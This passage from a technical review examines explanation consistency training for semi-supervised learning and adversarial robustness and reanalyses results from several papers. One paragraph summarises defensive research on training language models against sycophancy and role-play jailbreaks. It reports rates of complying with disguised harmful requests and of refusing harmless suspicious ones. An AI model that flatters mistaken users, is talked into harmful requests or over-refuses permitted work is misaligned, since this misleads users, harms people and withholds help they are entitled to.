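For most of training, α is 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a differently perturbed copy of the same image. Tarvainen and Valpola tested Mean Teacher on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 250 labels. The error rate was 27.8% with labelled data alone, 9.7% with the Π-model and 4.4% with Mean Teacher.

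In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) prove that output consistency under small random noise penalises the size of the input gradient in a simplified Π-model. (The "explanations" in their title are different networks that fit the same data, not attributions.) They also show that for a linear model, the output consistency loss is exactly the ordinary penalty on large weights. The explanation consistency loss does not penalise a linear model at all, so the two losses favour different networks.

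### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, replaces random noise with the small change that most alters the network's output. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to find such a change. VAT uses the network's current prediction as a "virtual" label instead, so it also works on unlabelled examples. It measures the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

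D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the class probabilities before and after the change, and the sum is over classes. D is zero if the probabilities are the same. If they go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, D is 0.23.

For each example, a training step works as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities for the input x and hold them fixed as the target.
2. Pick a random direction d and move the input a tiny distance along it, about a millionth of a unit. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the move.
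3. Rescale that gradient to a chosen length ε. This is the perturbation.
4. Compute the probabilities at the perturbed input and their divergence from the target.
5. Differentiate that divergence with respect to the weights, treating the target and the perturbation as constants, and add the result to the derivatives of the supervised loss.

Step 2 needs the tiny move because D is at its minimum at x, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. Close to x, D is about ½rᵀHr for a perturbation r, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D. The gradient after a tiny move along d is therefore proportional to Hd, and multiplying by H turns a vector towards the direction in which D grows fastest. For H = diag(4, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), Hd is (2.4, 0.8), which at unit length is (0.95, 0.32). A second round gives (0.997, 0.083). Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough,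 as two or four did not lower the error rate on CIFAR-10. Training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual and needs no second-order optimisation, because step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant.

For small ε, Miyato and colleagues show that the VAT penalty is about ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H. For a softmax classifier, H is the same matrix whose largest eigenvalue Smooth Surface Regularization penalises to stabilise saliency maps. VAT should therefore make explanations somewhat more stable too, at least when its perturbations are small. In practice they are often large. The best ε on CIFAR-10 produced images close to unrecognisable, and the approximation is a poor guide to the effect of changes that large.

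Choosing the direction of the perturbation adversarially, as VAT does, helps much more when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, VAT had an error rate of 1.36%, compared with 6.81% for random perturbations of the same kind. With 1,000 labels, the error rates were 1.27% and 1.58%.

Oliver and colleagues compared the three output methods with a supervised baseline, using the same network and 1,000 rounds of automatic tuning for each. The table gives the error rates.

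| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Π-model | 16.4% | 7.2% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| VAT | 13.9% | 5.6% |

VAT did best, but all the gains over the tuned baseline were smaller than those in earlier work. Laine and Aila had reported that the Π-model cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. With a well-tuned baseline, the error rate fell from 20.3% to 16.4%.

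### The argument from causes

Han and colleagues argue that keeping outputs consistent helps because a suitable perturbation leaves the causes of the label intact. A photograph gets the label "cat" because of the animal in it, and altering some pixels doesn't change that. A network that relies on those causes should therefore give the same output for the original and altered photographs.

But a network can also give the same output for a different reason. In one illustration from Han and colleagues, an adversarial perturbation greatly changes the saliency map for a picture of a cat while the output stays the same. An output consistency loss would miss this change. Learning the causes directly is impractical for large networks, so Han and colleagues use the explanation as a stand-in, which they expect to be closer to the causes than the output is. They also rely on the claim that consistent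 explanations imply consistent outputs, which is false, as shown in the previous section.

The cat example supports part of the argument. If the label has the same causes, with the same effects, in two images but the network's attributions differ, then at least one attribution doesn't match the causes. A change in explanation can therefore reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the output.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an attribution describes what the network uses, and a network can consistently use the wrong feature. Suppose every photograph of a cow in the training data shows grass, and no other photograph does. Let x₁ be 1 if the photograph shows a cow and x₂ be 1 if it shows grass. The scores 3x₁ and 3x₂ fit the labels equally well. Their gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 3) at every input, so both have an explanation consistency loss of zero. Unlabelled photographs from the same source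 don't help, because cows and grass appear together in those too.

Changing the perturbation doesn't help here either. If it removes the grass and keeps the cow, the score 3x₂ drops from 3 to 0, which gives an output consistency loss of 9. But the gradient is still (0, 3), so the explanation loss is still zero. In this case the output is a better proxy for the causes than the explanation is.

A network's explanations can change even when it has learned the causes correctly. Suppose the true score is x₁x₂, so each cause matters more when the other is strong. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes it from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). The penalty is 0.02, although the network is exactly right at both points. The explanation loss penalises this kind of interaction whether or not it is real.

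Other explanations of why output consistency works don't involve causes. One is the account above, in which the loss moves the boundary into gaps between clusters. *MIRRAMS* (2025) gives an information-based explanation, in which a consistency loss combined with a supervised loss trains the network to extract information about the label and discard the rest.

The cluster-based account carries over poorly to explanation consistency. In the example with a gap between 2 and 3, let the difference between the two logits be w(x − b), with the boundary at b. Its gradient is w wherever the boundary lies, so the explanation loss is zero at both b = 1.5 and b = 2.5 and does not push the boundary into the gap. Explaining the class probability instead of the logit would restore some of this pressure, because the probability curve bends on either side of the boundary. If ECT-SM improves accuracy, it may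 instead do so by making the network behave more simply around thousands of unlabeled images.

### Accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Han and colleagues tested ECT-SM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which each have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They kept 100, 200 or 1,000 labels, divided evenly between the classes, and used the remaining training images without labels. They trained a small convolutional network for 50 passes through the unlabelled data, or about 30,000 steps, and ran each experiment five times. The table shows the average test accuracy, in per cent, and its spread across the runs.

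| Dataset and labels | Labelled data only | VAT | ECT-SM | ECT-hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 68.90 ± 1.97 | 71.89 ± 1.41 | 72.37 ± 1.34 | 72.45 ± 1.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 200 | 73.50 ± 1.17 | 75.46 ± 0.86 | 76.23 ± 0.68 | 75.65 ± 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 81.10 ± 0.79 | 82.58 ± 0.73 | 82.92 ± 0.59 | 82.99 ± 0.61 |
| MNIST, 100 | 87.74 ± 1.46 | 88.61 ± 0.80 | 89.39 ± 1.24 | 88.97 ± 1.61 |
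| MNIST, 200 | 91.63 ± 0.55 | 92.15 ± 0.76 | 92.43 ± 0.92 | 92.69 ± 0.82 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 96.07 ± 0.23 | 96.64 ± 0.28 | 96.38 ± 0.15 | 96.80 ± 0.16 |

ECT-SM beat training on labelled data alone in all six settings. On Fashion-MNIST the gains were between 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain of 3.47 points with 100 labels is more than three times its standard error of about 1.07. On MNIST the gains were smaller and less certain. A network can therefore learn something useful from unlabelled images through an explanation consistency loss, even though the loss lacks the usual mechanism for this.

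The comparison with VAT is much less clear. ECT-SM was ahead in five of the six settings, by 0.28 to 0.78 points, and VAT was ahead on MNIST with 1,000 labels, by 96.64% to 96.38%. All six differences are smaller than two standard errors. With 100 Fashion-MNIST labels, for example, the difference is 0.48 points and its standard error is 0.87. The difference in VAT's favour is the largest relative to its standard error. With this much variation between runs, Han and colleagues would have needed about 130 runs of each method to reliably detect a true difference of half a point. Fewer might be enough if both methods used the same labelled images in each run, because the researchers could then compare them run by run. Readers can't make that comparison from the published averages and spreads.

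The evidence for ECT-hybrid is slightly stronger. It beat VAT in all six settings, by 0.16 to 0.56 points. Each difference is well within the noise, but winning all six would be unlikely if the methods were equally good and the settings independent. This result fits the earlier argument that the two losses restrain different things. The effect is small, though, and the hybrid needs more computation.

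VAT also performed far worse in Han and colleagues' experiments than in those of Miyato and colleagues, who invented it. With 100 MNIST labels, Miyato and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.36% for VAT, while Han and colleagues reported 11.39% for VAT and 10.61% for ECT-SM. Miyato and colleagues got 6.81% even with random perturbations. Different networks and training schedules may explain some of the gap. Han and colleagues also did little tuning, and their formula for VAT uses a squared difference between outputs instead of the divergence. They treated all their methods alike, so their comparison is still informative, but it doesn't show how ECT-SM would compare with a well-tuned VAT.

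The experiments used 1,000 labelled images for validation, ten times as many as the network trained on in the 100-label setting. Oliver and colleagues criticise this common practice, because anyone who really had those labels would train on them. Doing so would work much better on Fashion-MNIST, where ordinary supervised training with 1,000 labels reached 81.10%, while the best semi-supervised result with 100 labels was 72.45%.

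The training curves in the previous section, which were smoothest for ECT-hybrid, add little evidence of higher accuracy. They show that the optimisation worked, but a network can have a low consistency loss and still be inaccurate.

Han and colleagues attacked images to test whether the explanations stayed stable, but did not report how accurately the network classified them, so their statement that ECT-SM is inherently robust is untested in their own work. Miyato and colleagues did test accuracy for VAT, by perturbing CIFAR-10 images that two networks, one trained with VAT and one without, had both classified correctly. At perturbation sizes where people could still recognise the images, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes, including on images perturbed specifically to fool it.

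### Other explanations and other data

The closest follow-up is *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency*, a university course project in which Lee and Cho trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labelled images and 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 unlabelled ones. The loss combined a supervised term, an output consistency term and a term for changes in the Grad-CAM heatmap. They computed the heatmap at one of four depths in the network, which made twelve settings.

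The supervised baseline was 89.61% accurate, and the twelve settings improved on it by 0.31 points on average, with a spread of 0.59. Four of the twelve did worse than the baseline. The best reached 90.99%, but choosing the best of twelve overstates a method's accuracy, especially since Lee and Cho measured accuracy on the validation set rather than on separate test images.

They also tried leaving out the Grad-CAM term. For each amount of unlabelled data, they compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best of the four depths with the term, which was higher each time. Comparing it with the average of the four depths is fairer. By that measure, the Grad-CAM term raised accuracy by 0.3 points with 2,500 unlabelled images and 0.2 with 5,000, and lowered it by 0.1 with 10,000. Accuracy without the term varied by more than a point between runs, so these results are compatible with the term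 having no effect.

Accuracy can also fall when labels are plentiful. When Pillai and colleagues trained networks on all of ImageNet with their contrastive Grad-CAM loss, accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 74.6% for a ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 66.4% for the smaller ResNet-18. But the share of the ResNet-50's heatmap that fell inside the box people had drawn around the object rose from 55% to 72%. Accuracy improved on tasks that involved telling similar classes apart, such as species of bird, and improved more when few labels were available. Pillai and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation. Their loss needs no labels either, so they could add unlabelled images to the training.

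A loss that needs no labels can help even without extra data. *ATCON* (Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues, 2022) trains a network so that two attribution methods agree about the same image, with no random or adversarial perturbation. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap, uses a second method, Guided Backpropagation, to mask the less important parts of the image, and computes Grad-CAM again on the masked image. It then trains the network to increase the correlation between the two heatmaps. This training comes after ordinary supervised training, because agreement is useful only if the network has already learned something meaningful.

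On a small set of hospital videos, ATCON raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed events, by 6.6 points. On photographs of everyday objects, also with few training examples, it gained 2.9 points. The second stage reused the images from the first, so the gain came entirely from regularisation. Regularisation could also explain some of the gain from ECT-SM. Applying its loss to the labelled images alone would show how much the unlabelled ones contribute, but Han and colleagues did not report this test.

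*Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) starts with labels for 30% of the training set and has the network select which of the remaining examples to add. The network ended up more accurate than one trained on the full set from the start. The experiment's baselines also included several other methods that add examples gradually.

### The missing comparison with FixMatch

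*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), a much stronger output consistency method than VAT, appeared a year before explanation consistency training. The network first classifies a weakly altered copy of an unlabelled image, usually shifted by a few pixels or flipped. If it gives some class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the image's temporary label, and the network trains to predict it for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If no class reaches 95%, the image is left out of that step. Few images pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabelled data gain influence only as the network becomes more confident.

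Sohn and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same code. With 250 labels, the error rate was 54.3% for the Π-model, 32.3% for Mean Teacher and 5.1% for FixMatch. These methods differ by more than 20 points, while ECT-SM and VAT differed by less than one. FixMatch with 250 labels also reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best Grad-CAM consistency network with 5,000 labels, although FixMatch used more unlabelled images and a different network.

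No published study appears to have compared explanation consistency with FixMatch, and there seem to be no new semi-supervised tests of explanation consistency from 2025 or 2026. FixMatch is still a standard starting point. *CGMatch* (2025) treats it as the representative method of its type, and *SemAlign* (2026) builds on it to train networks that must also work on new kinds of images.

An explanation loss could in principle be added to FixMatch, but it would conflict with FixMatch's heavy distortions. One of them, Cutout, blanks out a patch of the image. If the patch covers a cat's face, the label should stay the same, but a faithful heatmap has to move to the ears or the body. The explanation loss would penalise the network for this correct response. A combined method would need to restrict the explanation loss to mild distortions, or compare heatmaps only where the image remains visible.

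### Outputs and activations in language models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison in language models, between training for consistent outputs and training for consistent internal activations. Both methods start with prompts that a model handles well and add material that should make no difference, such as the user's mistaken opinion or a role-playing story around a harmful request. The first method trains the model to give the altered prompt the same response as the original. The second penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the text that both share at the end. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute, whereas an attribution assigns credit for the output to parts of the input. If the final layer's activations match, the outputs must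 match too, which isn't true of attributions, as the previous section showed. The two methods reduced agreement with mistaken users about equally, but training for consistent outputs worked much better against disguised harmful requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of these requests after output training and 38.1% after activation training. However, it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 75.5% after output training compared with 88.3% after activation training. In a smaller model, output training on the mistaken-opinion prompts increased the distance between the activations on the original and altered prompts.

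## Evidence on resistance to adversarial attacks

Consistent explanations don't guarantee consistent predictions, so only experiments can show whether explanation consistency training makes labels harder to change. Han and colleagues didn't run such experiments, but other researchers have attacked networks trained with related penalties. The most useful comparison is between adversarial training alone and adversarial training with an explanation penalty, because almost any defence looks good compared with an ordinary network, whose accuracy under attack is often zero.

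Most of these experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and, after each step, brings the total change back within a permitted limit. A network can withstand a short attack and fail completely under one with more steps. Robustness benchmarks therefore use AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). The main studies below did not use AutoAttack, so some of their accuracies may be too high.

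### Robust Attribution Regularization

An early method of this kind comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. It is the RAR method that Sarkar and colleagues later used as a baseline. For each training example it minimises

ℓ(x) + λ · max over allowed x′ of s(IG(x, x′)),

where ℓ is the training loss and s measures the size of an attribution. IG(x, x′) is an Integrated Gradients attribution, but it differs from the usual one in two ways. It explains the loss instead of a class score, and its baseline is the original image x instead of a black image. It therefore divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the pixels. If the path from the black image to x′ passes through x, IG(x, x′) is exactly the difference between the attributions of the two images, so the penalty is a form of explanation consistency loss.

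Because Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the change in output, the scores here sum to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). The sum can't exceed the total size of the scores, so

ℓ(x′) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the scores after removing their signs. Suppose an attack on three pixels contributes 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3 to the loss. The loss rises by 1.0, and the total size is 2.6. A training method that kept the total size below 0.5 for every allowed x′ would also keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

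The penalty in ECT-SM gives no such guarantee, because it does not penalize a loss that is steep but linear. If the loss is linear with slope 10, moving x by 0.1 gives an Integrated Gradients score of 1, which the penalty on IG(x, x′) does penalize. This second penalty limits both the size of the gradient along the path and changes in it, so it covers both terms of the two-term bound.

The choice of s links the method to older ones. If s is the plain sum and λ is 1, the objective becomes ℓ(x) + max[ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)], which is ordinary adversarial training. Contributions of 4 and −4 would then cancel, even though the explanation had changed a great deal. If s is the total size and a single gradient at x replaces the average along the path, the objective becomes a penalty on the size of the input gradient. For a linear classifier, the sum and the total size give the same objective when the attack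 budget limits each pixel separately, because the worst attack moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and no contributions cancel.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM uses only the total size. IG-SUM-NORM trains on the attacked image and adds the total size as a penalty, so comparing it with adversarial training shows the effect of the explanation term. The table gives adversarial accuracy on handwritten digits, clothing, German traffic signs and flowers. The PGD attacks ran for 100 steps on the first two datasets and 40 on the others.

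| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.5% | 73.0% | 83.2% | 41.9% |
| IG-NORM | 81.4% | 66.0% | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 88.2% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 47.1% |

IG-NORM made the networks far more robust than ordinary training did, as expected from the inequality. But adding the explanation term to adversarial training lowered adversarial accuracy on three of the four datasets, by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points. On the fourth, the flowers dataset, accuracy rose by seven of the 136 test images, or about five points, which is less than the standard error of about six points. The extra term did make the explanations more stable on all four datasets.

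Networks trained with Sarkar and colleagues' importance-weighted penalty lost less accuracy. They correctly classified 71.6% of attacked Fashion-MNIST images and 82.3% of attacked traffic signs, slightly less than adversarially trained networks on both datasets.

One reason for the shortfall may be that the penalty is hard to minimise. When IG-NORM training ended on MNIST, the penalty was still 10 to 20 times as large as the classification loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect that second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the networks' design is unsuitable. They also found that training became very unstable as networks got deeper. A better optimiser might therefore improve the results, but these experiments don't show by how much.

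### Penalising changes in class activation maps

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger claim that robust explanations are enough to make a network robust, without training it to classify attacked images, provided that one measures changes in the explanation properly.

Their explanations are class activation maps (CAMs), the simpler method that Grad-CAM generalises. CAMs need a network whose last layer averages each feature map over the image and computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. The CAM for a class is the sum of the feature maps before averaging, weighted in the same way, so with the right scaling its cells add up to the class's logit.

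Let y be the correct class and y′ the class the attacker wants. The proposed measure is the average change in the two classes' maps,

D = ½(‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁).

If an attack succeeds, D must be at least half the original gap between the two logits. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class and 1 for the other. The attack has to close a gap of 4 by lowering the first logit, raising the second, or both. Each map adds up to its logit, so a map must change in total by at least as much as its logit does. Together the maps change by at least 4, so D is at least 2. An attacker who has to keep D below 2 can't change the label, whatever the size of the perturbation.

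The measure has to include the maps of both classes. An attacker could leave the correct class's logit at 5 and raise the other class's to 6, and the correct class's map need not change. Earlier researchers found it easy to fool a network while keeping one class's map almost the same, and Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to those researchers measuring only one class.

The proof is correct and consistent with the counterexample of the steep straight line. For h(x) = 10x the gradient is constant, but gradient times input is 10x, which changes whenever the output does. Any attribution that adds up to the output must also change when the output does. A penalty on changes in such an attribution therefore contains an output consistency loss, and its success would be little evidence about penalties on the plain gradient. In practice the output accounts for much of D. On MNIST the median of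 D was 9.8, and the median of the lower limit set by the logits was 8.1. On CIFAR-10 the medians were 4.4 and 3.5.

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks with two methods, Int and Int2, which both penalise only the change that a perturbation causes in the maps. Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, while Int2 searches for the one that most raises the classification loss, as an ordinary attack does. Since the defender doesn't know which class an attacker will choose, both methods weight the wrong classes by their predicted probabilities on the perturbed image. The next table gives adversarial accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack. During training, perturbations could reach 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

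| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 89.0% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% |
| Map of the correct class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 6.5% |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Int2 and adversarial training | 84.0% | 62.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% |

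Penalising the maps alone made the networks robust, and leaving out the wrong classes removed most of the benefit. Both findings fit the theory. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. On MNIST, Int and Int2 did worse than adversarial training against attacks of the size used in training (0.3) and better only against larger ones. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell from 89% at 0.3 to 1% at 0.35.

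On CIFAR-10 they were 10 to 12 points ahead at the perturbation size used in training. Each figure comes from 200 test images, so a difference that size has a standard error of about four points and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the adversarially trained network seems to have been unusually weak. It was a narrow version of WideResNet and reached only 17.0%, while a plain network with just three convolutional layers reached 28.5% with the same type of training. On that smaller network, adversarial training beat Int, which reached 21.5%. The training schedule may partly explain the WideResNet's weak result, because it raised the size of the perturbations gradually and reached 8/255 only at the very end.

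Boopathy and colleagues also tested on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes. Under changes of up to 2/255, Int kept 57.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for adversarial training. On clean images, Int had 66.0% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for adversarial training. The networks were trained with a budget of 0.003, so the attacks in this test were more than twice as large as any used in training.

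Two results suggest that Int and Int2 do more than make gradients useless to the attacker. Accuracy fell steadily as attacks got larger, and it levelled off as they took more steps. On MNIST, Int2's accuracy fell from 93.5% under 10 steps to 84.5% under 100, and stayed there at 200. IG-NORM's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 90.5% under 10 steps to 0.5% under 100.

This contradicts the 81.4% that Chen, Wu and colleagues reported for IG-NORM on MNIST, also with 100 steps and a budget of 0.3. The networks differed, and Boopathy and colleagues saved time by approximating the integral with only 5 points, while the original used 10 to find the attack and 50 to update the weights. Their version of IG-NORM may have been unfairly weak. The sharp drop in accuracy still shows how misleading a 10-step attack can be, and the two more recent studies below both used 10-step attacks.

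Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training networks to have explanations that people find easy to interpret also makes them more robust. They trained networks to have small gradients that point in the same direction as a given set of saliency maps. This improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by more than penalising the size of the gradient alone. However, the saliency maps came from a network that had already had adversarial training, so the new networks may just have copied its robust features. Smoothed versions of the maps improved robustness further, which Noack and colleagues take as evidence that the networks did more than copy. They don't offer the method as a practical defence. The method also trains a network to match a particular map, whereas a consistency loss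 only requires the map to stay the same.

### Adding the penalty to adversarial training and reversing its sign

The most direct test comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (they are a different group from Chen, Wu and colleagues). They took adversarial training and added the explanation consistency loss, minimising

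ℓ(x_adv) + λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²,

where x_adv is the attacked image and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises changes in the explanation, and a negative λ rewards them. If consistent explanations made predictions more robust, adversarial accuracy should rise with the first and fall with the second.

The table shows adversarial accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. ConvNet is a small network with three convolutional layers. The explanation is gradient times input, except in the last two rows, where it is the plain gradient, as in ECT-SM.

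| Dataset and network | No penalty | Penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 35.11% | 35.25% | 34.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.09% | 29.69% | 29.32% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 17.35% | 17.98% | 17.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 19.36% | 17.63% | 17.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 73.98% | 86.81% | 76.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 67.10% | 56.51% | 57.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet, plain gradient | 35.11% | 29.68% | 29.56% |
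| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, plain gradient | 29.09% | 37.69% | 32.28% |

For the ConvNet on CIFAR-10, the three accuracies are within 0.4 points of one another. The test set has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Most other combinations of network and dataset gave similar results. The clean accuracies of the three ConvNets were also nearly equal, at 64.6% to 64.9%, so the penalty didn't raise one kind of accuracy by lowering the other.

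The exceptions are large, but they don't form a pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised adversarial accuracy by 13 points in the ConvNet and lowered it by 11 in the ResNet-18. With the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ConvNet's adversarial accuracy by 5 points and raised the ResNet-18's by 9. In all four cases, the reversed penalty moved accuracy in the same direction as the original penalty, so the consistency of the explanations is unlikely to be the cause. Differences in how well training converged seem more likely. For example, the ConvNets trained with the plain gradient lost about 12 points of clean accuracy with either the original or the reversed penalty.

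The Fashion-MNIST results for the ConvNet also have a more basic problem, which is that accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The network correctly classified 62.85% of clean images and 73.98% of attacked images without the penalty, and 69.88% and 86.81% with it. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a properly measured adversarial accuracy can't be higher than the clean accuracy. These networks trained only on attacked images, and the attack depends on the correct label, so they may have learned to identify the label from the pattern of the attack. Counting an image as correct only if the network classified both versions correctly would have removed the anomaly. The 13-point gain on attacked images is therefore not good evidence that the penalty improves robustness.

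Two details of the method limit what we can conclude from the null results about explanation consistency training in general. The first is the choice of explanation. A penalty on gradient times input discourages steepness as well as curvature, so one might expect it to help more than ECT-SM's penalty, but a network can also satisfy it by shrinking its logits, which leaves the labels as easy to change as before. Some of the results are consistent with such shrinking. With the penalty, the squared distance between different images' attributions on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.9 to 3.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), as it would if all the scores had shrunk to a little under half their size.

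The second detail is the noise ζ, which Chen, Huang and colleagues describe as standard Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Unless their code scaled the noise down, the penalty compared each image with something close to static and measured very little about the images an attacker could reach. A penalty with a smaller step, or one that searched for the worst step as Int does, might have behaved differently.

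### Whether flattening made explanations less stable

Chen, Huang and colleagues also report a more surprising result, that the penalty made explanations easier to attack. This would mean that a loss designed to keep explanations steady has the opposite effect. (Their conclusion describes the effect as an improvement, but their introduction and results describe it as a reduction.)

Their attacker takes one image and tries to give it the heatmap of another. The measure of stability is the squared distance that remains at the end of the attack,

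‖I(x + δ) − I(x_target)‖²,

averaged over many pairs of images. A large remaining distance means that the attack failed. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.9 for the ConvNet without the penalty, 1.3 with the penalty and 7.6 with the reversed penalty. The reversed penalty therefore appears to give the most stable explanations.

The distance is not corrected for scale, so it falls when the attributions shrink, even if the attacker is no more successful. The starting distances differed in the same way, at 16.9, 3.6 and 19.0. So the attack on the network with the penalty finished closer to its target mostly because it started closer. Chen, Huang and colleagues notice the difference in starting distances but treat a large starting distance as a real source of stability, which it would be only if the attributions differed in pattern and not just in size.

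Dividing the final distance by the starting distance removes the effect of scale. The ratio is the share of the starting distance that remains after the attack, so a higher ratio means a more stable explanation. The table gives the ratios calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset and network | No penalty | Penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
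| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The fivefold difference between the first two ConvNets on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.41 versus 0.36. Even that difference is uncertain, because the paper gives the final distance without the penalty as 6.906 in one table and 6.206 in another, and the second figure would lower the 0.41 to 0.37. The reversed penalty is no longer consistently ahead, with the highest ratio in two of the six rows and the lowest in two others.

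Of the 19 combinations of dataset and network that used gradient times input, 14 had a lower ratio with the penalty than without it, and 11 had a lower ratio with the reversed penalty than without it. If anything, the penalty made explanations slightly less stable, though the ratio usually changed by only a few hundredths. These experiments therefore don't show that the penalty stabilised explanations, and they don't support the claim that making explanations change more slowly is generally harmful.

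The paper's evidence that the penalty flattened the network has the same weakness. The paper measures the curvature of the squared distance above. This curvature also falls when the attributions shrink, so some of the measured flattening may be due to shrinkage.

A separate experiment varied the strength of adversarial training using TRADES, a version that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on the divergence between predictions for clean and attacked images. As the weight of the penalty rose from 0.5 to 10, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.6% to 34.9%, and the final distance between explanations rose from 10.6 to 11.6. The paper interprets this as an improvement in both kinds of robustness, but the starting distance also rose, and the ratio of final to starting distance fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.62. Over this range, making the labels harder to change did not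 make the explanations harder to change. This supports the paper's main conclusion better than its own measure does.

### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

The largest reported gains come from *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, which appeared in March 2026. Its method, EGAT, includes a consistency penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps as one piece of a loss with four parts:

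1. The ordinary classification loss on the clean image.
2. An adversarial loss, with weight 0.5. It adds the divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images to 0.2 times the distance between their Grad-CAM heatmaps.
3. A guidance loss, with weight 1, which trains the heatmap to match a guide map of where the important regions should be.
4. A regulariser, with weight 1. It blends two images of the same class and trains the network to classify the blend correctly, with a heatmap that matches the blend of the two original heatmaps. It also keeps the heatmaps sparse.

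The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, so bright areas count as important and nobody has to mark the important regions by hand. Sarkar and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method that trained saliency maps to resemble the image, because it pushes attribution away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or there are bright pixels elsewhere.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on eight collections of photographs, four of everyday objects from different sources and four of wildlife from camera traps at different locations. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.02 and took 10 PGD steps. On Caltech101, one of the object collections, EGAT had an adversarial accuracy of 98.23%, compared with 38.51% for ordinary training. On LabelMe, a harder object collection, the figures were 55.66% and 4.24%. EGAT had higher adversarial accuracy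 than every other method on all eight collections, and its clean accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary training or slightly better.

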